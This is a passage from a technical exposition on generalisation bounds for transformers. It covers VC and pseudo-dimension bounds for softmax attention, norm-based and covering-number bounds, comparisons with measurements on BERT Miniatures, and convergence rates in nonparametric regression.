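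The bound is quadratic in W only if the number of exponentials stays fixed as the network grows, for example if we widen the ReLU layers without adding heads. If H grows in proportion to W, the bound is of order W⁴, as for sigmoid networks. Replacing the ReLUs with SiLU units, which compute $z/(1+e^{-z})$ and are common in language models, adds one exponential for each unit at each position. If the positional encoding is trainable, with a separate vector for each position, W itself grows with T and the bound grows like T⁶.

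### Adding layer normalisation

Standard transformers also use layer normalisation, which involves square roots, an operation that Theorem 8.14 does not cover. Dooley and colleagues include square roots by working from the theorems of Karpinski and Macintyre and of Khovanskii. For an architecture with a fixed number of parameters, they obtain a bound of order T⁴. Without layer normalisation, Theorem 8.14 already gives the same growth in T, with explicit dependence on W, L and H.

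Their proof has four steps.

1. Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem requires smooth functions, and a ReLU has a kink. For each ReLU at each position, the proof therefore considers both cases and replaces max(0, z) by z or by 0. The number of combinations is exponential in T, so log s is of order T.
2. It removes the softmax fractions. For each pair of positions, new unknowns $\sigma_{ij}$ and $\alpha_{ij}$ stand for the score and the attention weight. The first equals the polynomial that defines the score, and the second satisfies $\alpha_{ij}\sum_l e^{\sigma_{il}} = e^{\sigma_{ij}}$.
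3. It removes the square roots and the divisions in layer normalisation. If v is the quantity under the root, a new unknown z with $z^4 = v$ makes z² the positive root. Another unknown u with $uz^2 = w$ replaces the quotient of a numerator w and the root.
4. It counts the connected components. The new system has order T² unknowns, equations and exponentials. Khovanskii's bound then gives a log B of order T⁴, and the ReLU cases add only a term of order T.

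The equation $z^4 = v$ has two real solutions, z and −z, so the new system can have several solutions where the old one had one. Dooley and colleagues overlook this when they say the new unknowns are unique. But the extra copies can only raise the number of components, so the upper bound still holds.

With the usual bound from the VC dimension, the generalisation gap for m training sequences is of order

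$$\frac{T^2}{\sqrt m}$$

up to logarithms and a constant that depends on the architecture. Doubling the length of the sequences multiplies the sample size by 16. Even if the constant were 1, sequences of 1,000 tokens would require 10¹⁴ examples to bring the gap down to 0.1. The guarantee does hold for weights and inputs of any size.

### Functions that a fixed architecture cannot compute

An upper bound on the VC dimension also shows that some functions are out of reach, because a class cannot contain every function in a family with a larger VC dimension. Dooley and colleagues apply this to symmetric functions, whose value depends only on how often each symbol occurs in the input. With p symbols, the number of possible combinations of counts is

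$$\binom{T+p-1}{p-1},$$

and a symmetric function can give any answer for each of them. The family of all symmetric functions therefore has exactly this VC dimension. For six symbols it is about T⁵/120, which eventually exceeds any multiple of T⁴. So for long enough inputs, a given architecture with a given positional encoding cannot compute some of these functions, whatever its weights.

The required input length can be very large. For the million-parameter example without layer normalisation, the bound is about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ T⁴, and T⁵/120 exceeds it only once T reaches about 2 × 10¹⁷. Dooley and colleagues also apply the six-symbol result to encodings that vary freely with the input length, but the T⁴ bound does not cover this case. If we may choose a new encoding for each function, the encoding adds order T parameters, and their method gives a bound of order T⁶. We then need eight symbols,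 for which the number of combinations grows like T⁷.

If the alphabet has only one symbol, the length determines the input, so the encoding at position i can store the right answer for length i. The last position attends to itself and reads off the answer. With two symbols, Dooley and colleagues store the answer for inputs with i ones at position i. They adapt a known transformer for parity (whether the number of ones is odd or even), changing only the encoding from one symmetric function to the next. This gives a VC dimension of at least order T when the encoding is trainable.

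Another consequence is a limit on how precisely a transformer can read its input. Suppose the first position contains a real number x between 0 and 1, and the task is to output its b-th binary digit. As x increases from 0 to 1, this digit equals 1 on $2^{b-1}$ separate intervals. The third digit, for example, is 1 on four intervals, which start at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. Dooley and colleagues show that, with all weights and other inputs fixed, the values of x for which a transformer outputs 1 form at most $2^{O(T^4)}$ intervals. So b can grow no faster than T⁴, even if the position of the digit is built into the weights. The argument is similar to the one that limits bit extraction in ReLU networks.

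This also rules out using a single number to store unlimited information. William Merrill and colleagues argued in 2022 that a transformer with hard attention could decide any language by packing all T input bits into one rational number and passing it to a feedforward part that makes the decision. But the yes/no functions on T bits together have VC dimension $2^T$, so no softmax architecture of fixed size can compute all of them for large T.

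Unlimited precision in the weights still has some effect. Dooley and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that checks whether the fraction of ones in its input is below a stored constant. For a suitable uncomputable constant, no computer program can do this for all inputs. The proofs of these limits do not cover rounding, so the limits do not apply to transformers that round intermediate results.

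### Split VC dimension

The VC dimension measures a class of functions, so it is not useful for analysing a single trained transformer. Alexander Kozachinskiy and colleagues introduced the split VC dimension in 2025 to analyse a single function on sequences. We divide the T positions into two groups and treat the entries in one group as parameters and those in the other as inputs. This turns the function into a class, and the split VC dimension is the largest VC dimension of this class over all ways of dividing the positions.

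In the index task, for example, the input is a list of T − 1 bits followed by a number j, and the answer is the j-th bit. If we treat the bits as parameters and j as the input, the class shatters all T − 1 values of j, because the list can contain any pattern. The split VC dimension is therefore at least T − 1. A one-layer softmax transformer can solve the task with scores that peak at position j, much like the retrieval heads in the hard-attention construction. Kozachinskiy and colleagues had shown that one layer is not enough when the transformer must give its answer at an additional blank position.

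For a trained transformer, Dooley and colleagues prove an upper bound of order T⁶ on the split VC dimension. Treating up to T positions as parameters raises the number of exponentials in the proof from order T² to order T³, and Khovanskii's bound squares that number. The T⁶ bound does not restrict functions on text, because with an alphabet of A symbols the entries that serve as parameters have at most $A^T$ settings, so every function has a split VC dimension of at most T log₂ A. The bound only has consequences when the inputs are real numbers, as in the digit-reading task.

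In 2026, Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that recurrent networks and one-layer softmax transformers cannot perform certain tasks. They described finding a task that multi-layer transformers with unlimited precision cannot perform as an open problem. The results on symmetric functions and binary digits address that problem.

### When a finite pseudo-dimension is enough

Some applications only need the pseudo-dimension to be finite. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, study in-context learning, in which a trained transformer receives a few examples of a new task in its prompt and solves the task without changing its weights. Each of the m training examples is a small regression problem, made up of several pairs (x, y) and one further x whose y the transformer has to predict. The best possible predictor averages over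 all regression functions that could have produced the pairs, weighted by how plausible they are. If we clip its output to a suitable range, the trained transformer's excess risk over this predictor is at most

$$2\times(\text{approximation error}) + C\,\frac{d\,\log^3 m}{m},$$

where d is the pseudo-dimension of the transformer class and C a constant. The approximation error is the mean squared distance between the ideal predictor and the nearest transformer in the class. A large enough architecture makes this term small, and once the architecture is fixed, the second term tends to zero as m grows, provided that d is finite.

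The usual way to control the second term is to cover the space of weights with a fine grid and argue that a small change in the weights hardly changes the output. That works only if the weights and inputs are bounded. For f(x) = wx, changing w by 0.01 changes the output by 0.01|x|, so no grid is fine enough for every x. Here the prompts contain noisy values of y, which can be arbitrarily large, and the weights are unbounded. The pseudo-dimension avoids this problem because it does not depend on the size of the weights or inputs.

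Ma and colleagues use model theory, a branch of mathematical logic, to prove that d is finite. They consider all sets described by formulas with addition, multiplication, comparisons, the exponential function and the cumulative distribution function of the normal distribution. Any such set on the real line is a finite union of intervals and points. These formulas therefore cannot define the sine function, which is positive on infinitely many separate intervals. By a general theorem, any family of sets given by one such formula with real parameters has finite VC dimension. The regions under the graphs of softmax transformers form such a family, so their pseudo-dimension is finite.

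The proof covers ReLU and SiLU units as well as GELU units, which multiply their input by the normal distribution function. It gives no value for d, so the guarantee holds for "sufficiently large" m, with no explicit threshold. Ma and colleagues note that a more detailed analysis would give a bound polynomial in the size of the architecture. Theorem 8.14 already gives such a bound for their transformers with ReLU or SiLU units, which have no layer normalisation. It does not apply directly to GELU, because the normal distribution function is not one of the operations the theorem allows.

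### Is softmax attention really harder to learn?

It is not known whether the T⁴ in the upper bound reflects a real difference between softmax and hard attention. Dooley and colleagues compare it with a lower bound of order T, but the upper bound assumes a fixed number of parameters, whereas the lower bound relies on a positional encoding with order T trainable parameters. With that many parameters, even the hard-attention bound LW log(TW) grows like T log T, so a VC dimension of order T does not distinguish softmax from hard attention.

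For a fixed number of parameters, the retrieval construction of Yang and colleagues gives a lower bound for softmax. In that construction, a single position always has the highest score, so if we multiply the scores by a large enough constant, the network gives the same yes/no answers with softmax. Some softmax transformers therefore have a VC dimension of at least order WL log T, which leaves a gap between log T and T⁴.

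In a very simple case we can show that the fast growth comes from the proof. Take one head whose only trainable parameter θ multiplies all the scores $s_j$, and let its values $V_j$ be numbers. The output at the last position exceeds a threshold t exactly when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} (V_j - t)\,e^{\theta s_j} > 0 .$$

This sum has at most T − 1 zeros in θ unless it is zero everywhere. With m sequences, each with its own threshold, there are at most m(T − 1) zeros, which split the possible values of θ into at most m(T − 1) + 1 intervals. Each interval and each zero gives one pattern, so there are at most 2m(T − 1) + 1 patterns. For T = 1,000 and m = 15 this is 29,971, fewer than the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 needed for shattering. The pseudo-dimension is therefore at most 14, whereas Karpinski and Macintyre's theorem with Khovanskii's count gives a bound of about a million. For general T, the pseudo-dimension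 grows no faster than log T.

Softmax makes this class richer than hard attention would, but the increase in pseudo-dimension is only logarithmic in T. With hard attention, only the sign of θ would matter, so the class would contain at most three functions and have a pseudo-dimension of at most 1.

Extending this to a whole transformer would take more than a better version of Khovanskii's theorem. Even without the q² in log B, the added unknowns would contribute a term of order T² log T. Splitting all the ReLUs at once contributes another term, of order T, which the layer-by-layer argument for hard attention avoids. A proof of logarithmic growth would have to eliminate all three terms, and nobody has yet removed even the (WU)² from the bound for sigmoid networks. Softmax transformers may therefore need hardly more examples than hard-attention ones, but the known results do not prove it.

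## Limits on weights and Lipschitz constants

The pseudo-dimension bounds for networks hold for weights of any size. For ordinary ReLU networks, limiting the size of the weights does not lower the pseudo-dimension, however strict the limit.

### Scaling a shattered set

Let f be the function computed by a feedforward ReLU network with L layers, and let c be a number between 0 and 1. Multiplying every weight matrix by c and the biases of each layer ℓ by $c^\ell$ changes the network's output from f(x) to $c^L f(x)$. This is because max(0, cz) = c max(0, z), so the outputs of layer ℓ shrink by a factor of $c^\ell$.

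Suppose the network pseudo-shatters n points with thresholds $t_i$. This takes only $2^n$ functions, so a small enough c brings all their parameters below any positive cap. We use the same c for every function. Then

$$c^L f_b(x_i) > c^L t_i \quad\text{exactly when}\quad f_b(x_i) > t_i ,$$

so the capped network pseudo-shatters the same points with thresholds $c^L t_i$. The capped class is part of the full class, so the two pseudo-dimensions are equal. The argument works equally well for a cap on single weights, on a norm of each matrix, or on the network's Lipschitz constant in its inputs, because c shrinks all of these.

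The network with one ReLU, $w\max(0, vx+u)+b$, pseudo-shattered the points 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds 0, 1 and 2. Multiplying $w$, $v$ and $u$ by 0.05 and $b$ by $0.05^2$ keeps every parameter within ±0.1. The thresholds become 0, 0.0025 and 0.005, and the pseudo-dimension is still 3. However, some outputs now differ from their thresholds by only 0.00125, where before the difference was always at least 0.5. With the cap, any two functions in the class differ by almost the same amount at all inputs between 1 and 3, so at a margin of γ = 0.05 the fat-shattering dimension on that interval is 1. A cap on the weights can therefore improve guarantees based on margins and covering numbers, which depend on the scale of the outputs.

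### Softmax and skip connections

The scaling argument fails for softmax attention. Multiplying the query and key matrices by c multiplies the scores by c², which changes the attention weights. With c = 0.1, the weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 from the first softmax example all become close to a third.

Capping the weights may not reduce the pseudo-dimension. Suppose the attention head whose only parameter θ multiplies the scores must have |θ| ≤ 0.01. We can choose 512 values of θ in that range and 512 different scores $s_j$. A sum of 512 exponentials has at most 511 zeros, so we can always solve for values $V_j$ that give $\sum_j V_j e^{\theta s_j}$ any signs we like at the 512 chosen θ. We can therefore choose nine sequences for which the signs of these sums give the nine binary digits of the index of θ, so the class pseudo-shatters the sequences with all thresholds at zero. For T positions,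 the pseudo-dimension is at least log₂ T rounded down, for any positive cap.

Skip connections cause a different difficulty for the scaling argument. Scaling the weights of $x + g(x)$ gives $x + c\,g(x)$, because the copy of $x$ has no weight to scale. A single skip connection around the whole network does not change the pseudo-dimension, since it adds the same function to every member of the class. With two blocks, however, the second receives $x + c\,g_1(x)$, which is nearly $x$ when $c$ is small. The output is then close to $x + c\,(g_1(x) + g_2(x))$, so the blocks act in parallel rather than in sequence. The scaling argument therefore does not settle whether a cap lowers the pseudo-dimension of such networks.

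A cap on the weights also does little to limit attention scores if the inputs are unbounded. Dividing the query and key matrices by ten and multiplying the inputs by ten leaves the scores unchanged. The bounds below therefore assume limits on both the weights and the inputs, except where stated.

### Covering the weights

The simplest way to use a limit on the weights is to cover the space of weights. Suppose the W weights lie in a ball of radius R, and moving them by a distance η changes the output by at most Λη for every allowed input. Then an (ε/Λ)-cover of the ball gives an ε-cover of the functions.

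To count the cover, take a largest set of points in the ball that are more than δ apart. Balls of radius δ/2 around them do not overlap, and they all fit into a ball of radius R + δ/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most $(1+2R/\delta)^W$ points, which is at most $(3R/\delta)^W$ if δ ≤ R. With δ = ε/Λ,

$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le W\log\frac{3R\Lambda}{\varepsilon}.$$

A thousandfold increase in Λ adds only 6.9W, but Λ can grow exponentially with depth. In the chain $f(x) = w_L\cdots w_2 w_1 x$ with every weight at most 2, a change in $w_1$ passes through L − 1 further multiplications, so its effect can grow by a factor of $2^{L-1}$. In general, if each layer can enlarge a change by a factor κ > 1, then log Λ is of order L log κ, and the covering bound is of order

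$$W\Big(L\log\kappa + \log\frac R\varepsilon\Big).$$

The term LW is close to the pseudo-dimension bound of order LW log W. *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation* (2024) shows that such a term is sometimes unavoidable. For fully connected networks of width n whose weights lie between −B and B, with B ≥ 1, the logarithm of the covering number is, up to constants,

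$$n^2L\,\log\frac{(n+1)^L B^L}{\varepsilon},$$

where n²L is about the number of parameters. The matching lower bound requires a width and depth of at least 60 and ε below ½. The numerator is roughly the largest output such a network can produce, so clipping the outputs might allow smaller covers. The cap does help at very fine scales, where log(1/ε) multiplies W here but LW log W in the pseudo-dimension bound.

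The cap makes a much larger difference for softmax transformers. Suppose all vectors entering a layer have length at most 1, and each moves by at most η. Let $B_V$, $B_{QK}$ and $B_C$ be upper bounds on the spectral norms (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) of the value matrix, the combined query–key matrix and the layer's output matrix.

- The values move by at most $B_V\eta$.
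- Each score depends on two vectors that both move, so it changes by at most $2B_{QK}\eta$.
- The changes in the attention weights add up to at most twice the largest change in a score, for any number of positions. This moves the average of the values by at most $4B_{QK}B_V\eta$.

With an activation function of Lipschitz constant $L_\sigma$, the layer therefore enlarges the change by at most

$$\kappa = L_\sigma B_C B_V\,(1 + 4B_{QK}).$$

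The covering bound does not depend on the length T, whereas the pseudo-dimension bound for softmax grows like T⁴. Trauger and Tewari (2024), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, mention an earlier length-independent bound of this type. They call such bounds "parameter-counting" because the number of parameters appears outside the logarithm and the norms appear inside it.

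A dependence on T returns if the weights may grow with T. If the position vectors in the retrieval head from the section on hard attention are scaled down to keep their length bounded, the best score exceeds the next by only about 1/T². Increasing the query–key weights by a factor of T² raises the gap to 1, and the right position then gets at least 56 per cent of the attention, enough to recover its bit. The radius R is then of order T², so log R contributes the familiar log T.

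### Norms in place of the parameter count

When a network has far more parameters than training examples, even W alone is too large. We can remove it from the bound by covering the weights unevenly, starting with linear functions $\langle w, x\rangle$ of k inputs. Suppose the absolute values of the weights add up to at most A and the inputs have length at most r. Draw a coordinate at random with probability proportional to the size of its weight, and record A or −A there according to the weight's sign. The average of q such draws has the right mean and a typical distance from w of at most A/√q. For an error of ε we need q = (Ar/ε)² draws, and each has at most 2k + 1 possible results if we include zero. Hence

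$$\log N(\varepsilon) \le \Big(\frac{Ar}{\varepsilon}\Big)^2\log(2k+1).$$

The argument, known as Maurey's sparsification lemma, also works for a matrix if we treat its entries as one long vector. Consider a 512 × 512 matrix, which has 262,144 entries, with r = 1:

| Sum of absolute entries, A | Accuracy ε | Log cover size from the norm | Log cover size from the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
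| 10 | 0.1 | 132,000 | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 0.01 | 13 million | 2.1 million |
| 512 | 0.1 | 345 million | 2.5 million |

The norm gives the smaller cover only when A is small and the accuracy coarse. Even the identity matrix has A = 512.

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, brought weight norms into the theory of network classifiers. The conference version, Bartlett (1996), considers L layers of sigmoid units in which the absolute weights at each unit add up to at most A. The probability of misclassification exceeds an estimate closely related to the squared training error by at most the order of

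$$(cA)^{L(L+1)/2}\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{m}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where c is a constant. The number of weights does not appear, so such a network may have many more weights than examples. But the exponent is 3 for two layers and 55 for ten.

Later work on feedforward networks reduced the explicit dependence on depth L from exponential to polynomial and then to √L (reviewed in Truong, 2024, *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*). These bounds still include the product of the layers' norms, so they grow exponentially with depth if a typical norm exceeds 1.

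### Norm-based bounds for transformers

Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved the first norm-based bound for attention. They assume that

- every input vector has length at most r,
- each weight matrix has a limited spectral norm,
- the lengths of each matrix's columns add up to at most A, and
- each layer shortens any vector longer than 1 to length 1, a variant of layer normalisation.

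The output is a weighted sum, with weights of length at most ω, of the final vector at one position. For width n, the logarithm of the covering number is then at most of order

$$\kappa^{O(L)}\,\frac{r^2\omega^2A^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(nmT).$$

The bound depends on T only through a logarithm because the softmax output is accurate whenever the largest error in any position's score is small, even if the errors add up to a large total. The proof covers the matrices on all mT training vectors at once, and for linear functions with bounded norms the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of vectors. With n = 512 and a million training sequences, increasing T from 1,000 to 1,000,000 raises the logarithm in the bound from 27 to 34. A trainable positional encoding could make the bound grow linearly with T.

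Depth matters far more. For an output error of ε, both parameter counting and the norm-based cover require covering the first layer's weights to within about ε/κ^L. With parameter counting, the log covering number depends on this precision through a logarithm, which contributes a term L log κ. The norm-based cover has an inverse square in place of the logarithm, which contributes a factor of κ^{2L}. Even with κ = 1, each of the L layers may contribute only ε/L to the error, so the norm-based log covering number rises by a factor of L² per layer and L³ in total. This adds a factor of $L^{3/2}$ to the bound on the generalisation gap.

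Edelman and colleagues remark that the exponential dependence disappears if all spectral norms are at most 1 and the activation function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. But κ can still be as large as 5 under these conditions, by the formula with 1 + 4$B_{QK}$. The same lemma, which Trauger and Tewari restate, guarantees κ ≤ 1 only if the value and output matrices are small enough to compensate. A skip connection can add as much as 1 to the factor, so the method cannot then give a factor below 1.

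A norm limit must be loose enough to keep useful functions in the class. Edelman and colleagues show that one attention head followed by a feedforward network can compute any yes/no function of s of the T input bits. The query matrix needs a norm of order log(Ts), the other attention matrices need norms of order s, and the feedforward weights may need norms exponential in s. The query norm therefore adds a little more dependence on the input length T.

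Trauger and Tewari remove the explicit log T. They limit the sum of the absolute values of each matrix's entries, which lets them use Maurey's lemma to approximate the matrix itself. The same approximation then works for every vector of bounded length, however many there are. The factor κ^{O(L)} remains. The sum of absolute values can be up to √n times the sum of column lengths, or 22.6 times for n = 512, whereas √log(nmT) was only about 5 in the example with 1,000 positions.

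They also trained a one-layer transformer with two heads to report the majority among nine fixed positions in a sequence of bits. With 300 training sequences and lengths from 20 to 200, neither the largest sum of absolute weights nor the largest generalisation gap over five runs showed a trend with length. This supports treating the norms as independent of T for a task whose answer depends on nine positions, but it is little evidence about tasks that use the whole sequence.

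All these bounds assume a cap chosen before training. To apply one to a trained network, we can use it for the caps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on at once, with failure probabilities that add up to δ. We then pick the smallest cap that covers the network's norm, which is at most twice that norm. Using many caps adds only a small logarithmic term to the bound.

### Low rank and faster rates

A matrix of rank r maps all its inputs into an r-dimensional space, and an n × n matrix of this kind has only r(2n − r) free parameters. Truong turns this into a covering bound of order

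$$r(2n-r)\,\log\frac{B_xB_w}{\varepsilon}$$

for inputs of length at most $B_x$ and a spectral norm of at most $B_w$. With n = 512 and r = 64, the first factor is 61,440 instead of 262,144. Truong combines this bound with a norm-based one, using whichever is smaller at each scale, and obtains length-independent guarantees for single-layer transformers.

Trained matrices usually have full rank, but many of their singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions, may be small. Keeping only the $r$ largest singular values changes the output by at most $B_x$ times the $(r+1)$-th, where $B_x$ bounds the norm of the input. A matrix can therefore have a low effective rank when only coarse accuracy is needed.

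Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer*, aim for an excess risk of order 1/m instead of 1/√m. They use the offset Rademacher complexity,

$$\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{g}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\big(\sigma_i\,g(x_i)-\beta\,g(x_i)^2\big)\right],$$

where g is the excess loss and β > 0 sets a penalty for large excess losses. Among N functions, one of size a can gain about $a\sqrt{2\log N/m}$ by matching the random signs, but it pays βa². The difference is at most log N/(2βm) for any a, which is where the rate 1/m comes from. For matrices of limited rank, log N grows only logarithmically as the cover gets finer. A cover of accuracy 1/m then gives an excess risk of order

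$$\frac{W_r\,(L\log\kappa+\log m)}{m},$$

where $W_r$ is the number of free parameters given the ranks.

Li and colleagues state their results for any Lipschitz loss, including absolute loss, but the fast rate does not hold that generally. If only one input can occur, the class reduces to a set of constants, and the earlier example with probabilities ½ + η and ½ − η shows that the excess risk under absolute loss can fall no faster than 1/√m. For squared loss, the fast rate holds when the class contains the regression function.

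Their norm-based theorem also appears to take the logarithm of Trauger and Tewari's bound by mistake, since that bound is already on the logarithm of a covering number. Without the second logarithm, the excess risk is of order $K/(m\delta^2) + \delta$ for a cover of accuracy $\delta$, where $K$ collects the norms and the depth factor. The best choice of $\delta$ gives a rate of $m^{-1/3}$, slower than the usual $1/\sqrt{m}$.

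### Layer factors in trained models

*Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) connects the parameter count and the norms by measuring each matrix by $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$, where the $\sigma_i$ are its singular values, for some p between 0 and 2. This quantity is the rank at p = 0 and the sum of the squared entries at p = 2. The proof splits each matrix at a threshold, covers the part with large singular values by counting parameters, and covers the rest using its norm. The guarantee holds for all p at once, so one can choose the best p for each matrix after training.

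In their simplified model, each layer has three n × n matrices. If we limit only the spectral norms, the generalisation gap is of order

$$\frac{n\sqrt{L\log(mT)}}{\sqrt m}$$

at p = 0, compared with $\kappa^LL^{3/2}n$ in place of $n\sqrt L$ for Edelman and colleagues' bound and $\kappa^LL^{3/2}n^{3/2}$ for Trauger and Tewari's. Since the model has W = 3Ln² parameters in these matrices, n√L is just √(W/3). The simplified statement also leaves out logarithms, and log κ^L is itself proportional to L. Restoring it gives √(LW log κ), as in the bound from covering the weights.

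Sakai and Imaizumi then computed the main factors of the bounds for 24 models from BERT Miniatures, a public family of small trained language models. The models had 2 to 12 layers and widths from 128 to 768. Sakai and Imaizumi's factor grew more slowly with depth and width than the one based on Edelman and colleagues' bound. The column-length and absolute-entry norms of the trained matrices increased with width, so we cannot treat them as constants when we compare models of different sizes.

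In all 24 models, p = 0 was the best choice for every matrix in every layer. For the attention matrices this is partly by design, because each head has queries and keys of length 64, which limits the rank to 64. The feedforward matrices have no such limit, so a positive p could have helped there, but the increase it caused outweighed the reduction from the smaller norm. The increase arises because any positive p introduces a power of the product of the later layers' factors. This effect was largest in the early layers, which have the most layers after them.

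These figures compare rates of growth, not actual guarantees, because Sakai and Imaizumi scaled each curve to 1 at the smallest model and left skip connections, standard layer normalisation, biases and embeddings out of their factors. Within those limits, the measurements support bounds based on parameter counts, with an allowance for low rank, over bounds based on norms alone.

### When each bound is smaller

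The table lists the factors that multiply 1/√m in the generalisation gap, for κ > 1. It leaves out constants and most logarithms, and A is the norm each bound uses.

| Bound | Limits required | Size and depth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-dimension, hard attention | none | √(LW log(TW)) | inside the logarithm |
| Pseudo-dimension, softmax | none | depends on architecture | T² |
| Covering the weights | weights and inputs | √(LW log κ) | none |
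| Sakai and Imaizumi, rank r | spectral norms, rank, inputs | √(Lnr) · √(L log κ) | √log T |
| Edelman and colleagues | spectral norms, column lengths, inputs | $A\kappa^LL^{3/2}$ | √log T |
| Trauger and Tewari | spectral norms, absolute entries, inputs | $A\kappa^LL^{3/2}$ | none |

For a numerical comparison, take width n = 512 and a layer factor of κ = 2. This is the factor for ReLUs when the value and output matrices have spectral norm 1 and the query–key matrix has spectral norm ¼. With four layers, W is 3.1 million, and with 24 layers it is 18.9 million. If we set all constants to 1 and ignore the remaining logarithms, the parameter count gives √(LW log 2), and the norm-based bounds give $A\,2^LL^{3/2}$. The number of examples for a gap of 0.1 is then:

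| Depth | Parameter count | Norm-based, A = 10 | Norm-based, A = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 870 million | 160 million | 430 billion |
| 24 | 31 billion | 4 × 10²² | 10²⁶ |

At depth 4, the norm-based bound is smaller if A is below about 23. At depth 24, A would have to be below 0.00001. It cannot be that small here, because A is at least the spectral norm, and two of the matrices in each layer have spectral norm 1. Adding up the layer factors exactly instead of using $L^{3/2}$ lowers the norm-based factor at depth 24 about fiftyfold, which is far too little to make that bound smaller.

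If κ is 1, the factor is √W in the parameter-count bound and $AL^{3/2}$ in the norm-based bound. The norm-based bound is then smaller when A is below about 220 at depth 4, or below about 37 at depth 24. Greater width also makes the norm-based bound compare better, but only if A stays fixed as n grows, and A did not stay fixed in the BERT models.

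## Convergence rates in regression

When we use a network to estimate an unknown function from noisy data, we have to choose the network's size. A network that is too small approximates the function poorly, while a larger one needs more examples to keep its estimation error low. Balancing these two errors gives the rate at which the excess risk falls as the number of examples m grows. This rate depends heavily on whether the pseudo-dimension bound is of order W or W².

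### Balancing approximation and estimation

Suppose y = f*(x) + noise, where x has k coordinates in [0,1] and the noise has mean zero. All we assume about f* is that it is smooth. For 0 < s ≤ 1, smoothness s means that

$$|f^*(x) - f^*(x')| \le C\,\|x-x'\|^s$$

for some constant C, so s = 1 is the Lipschitz condition. For s > 1, f* must have derivatives up to the largest integer below s, and the highest ones must satisfy the same condition with the remaining part of s as the exponent. Functions of this kind are called Hölder functions.

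For s ≤ 1, we can approximate f* by dividing the cube of inputs into $n^k$ cells of side 1/n and using one constant per cell. The error is of order $n^{-s}$. A network needs a fixed number of parameters per cell, so W is proportional to $n^k$ and the squared error is of order $W^{-2s/k}$. Achieving this order of error when s > 1 requires a polynomial in each cell instead of a constant, and the depth of a ReLU network has to grow logarithmically with the accuracy.

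Under squared loss, the fast-rate argument gives an estimation error of order d log(m)/m. The class need not contain f*. If it does not, the approximation error is added, multiplied by a constant. With d of order $W^a$, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is at most of order

$$W^{-2s/k} + \frac{W^a}{m}.$$

The two terms are equal when $W = m^{k/(2s+ak)}$, which gives the rate

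$$m^{-2s/(2s+ak)}.$$

ReLU networks of fixed depth have a = 1, up to a logarithmic factor, which gives the rate $m^{-2s/(2s+k)}$. The quadratic bound for softmax attention has a = 2, which gives $m^{-s/(s+k)}$.

For s = 1 and k = 8, these rates are $m^{-1/5}$ and $m^{-1/9}$. Halving the bound on the excess risk takes 2⁵ = 32 times as much data with a = 1, and 2⁹ = 512 times as much with a = 2. With a million examples and all constants set to 1, the linear bound leads to a network with 63,000 parameters and an approximation error of 0.063. The quadratic bound leads to a network with 464 parameters and an error of 0.22, because it gives a poor guarantee for larger networks.

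### The minimax rate

No procedure can guarantee a better rate than $m^{-2s/(2s+k)}$ for all functions of smoothness s. To see why, divide the cube into $N = h^{-k}$ cells of side h and place a bump in each, pointing up or down. A bump of this width can have a height of order $h^s$ without violating the smoothness condition. If the inputs are spread evenly, each cell contains about $mh^k$ examples, and averaging them reduces the noise to about $1/\sqrt{mh^k}$. When this is at least the height of the bump, any procedure will get the direction of many bumps wrong. The two are equal at $h = m^{-1/(2s+k)}$, where the squared error is

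$$h^{2s} = m^{-2s/(2s+k)}.$$

This is called the minimax rate, because it is the best possible guarantee for the worst function.

The bumps also limit how well a class can approximate. If each of the $2^N$ combinations has a function in the class that is closer to it than the height of the bumps, these functions have the right signs at all N centres, so the class shatters them. A class therefore needs a pseudo-dimension of order at least $\varepsilon^{-k/s}$ to achieve an error of ε at every point. The squared approximation error is thus at least of order $d^{-2s/k}$, and balancing this against d/m gives the minimax rate again.

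A quadratic pseudo-dimension therefore does not worsen the convergence rate if the approximation error falls fast enough to compensate. ReLU networks of fixed width and growing depth have pseudo-dimension d of order W², but for s ≤ 1 bit extraction also reduces their squared approximation error to the order of $W^{-4s/k}$, so they still reach the minimax rate. The softmax bound is also quadratic, but the approximation results used with it give a squared error of order only $W^{-2s/k}$.

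### Softmax transformers with unlimited weights

For s ≤ 1, Jiao and colleagues derived the rate $m^{-s/(s+k)}$, up to a factor of (log m)³, for transformers with softmax attention. These transformers have ReLU feedforward layers, skip connections around both the attention and feedforward layers, and no layer normalisation. The input is a sequence of T vectors, so k is T times the number of coordinates per vector.

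1. A feedforward layer rounds every coordinate to a grid. The positional encoding has already added 0, 2, 4 and so on to the vectors, which keeps the positions apart.
2. One attention head gives each position of each rounded sequence its own vector, so that the vector at a single position identifies the whole sequence.
3. A second feedforward layer looks up the desired output, using three ReLUs for each of these vectors.

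A ReLU layer is continuous, so the rounding fails in thin strips between the cells. We can make these strips as thin as we like, so they hardly affect the average squared error if the inputs have a bounded density. To make the error small everywhere, Jiao and colleagues shift the input slightly in both directions along each coordinate and take medians of the outputs, which requires $3^k$ copies of the network.

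As the accuracy increases, only the feedforward layers get wider, so the bound on d grows no faster than W². Jiao and colleagues say the rate is slow because this bound is loose.

For long sequences, even the minimax rate is extremely slow. With 1,000 positions of one coordinate each and s = 1, halving the excess risk takes $2^{501}$ times as much data. This limit applies to every learning procedure, so smoothness alone is too weak an assumption to explain successful learning from long inputs.

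### Dependent data

Jiao and colleagues also consider time series, where the task is to predict y from the last T observations. The training examples are overlapping windows of the series, so they are not independent. To measure the dependence, let β(j) be the largest change that knowledge of the past makes to the probability of any event at least j steps later, averaged over possible pasts. A series is β-mixing if β(j) tends to zero as j grows.

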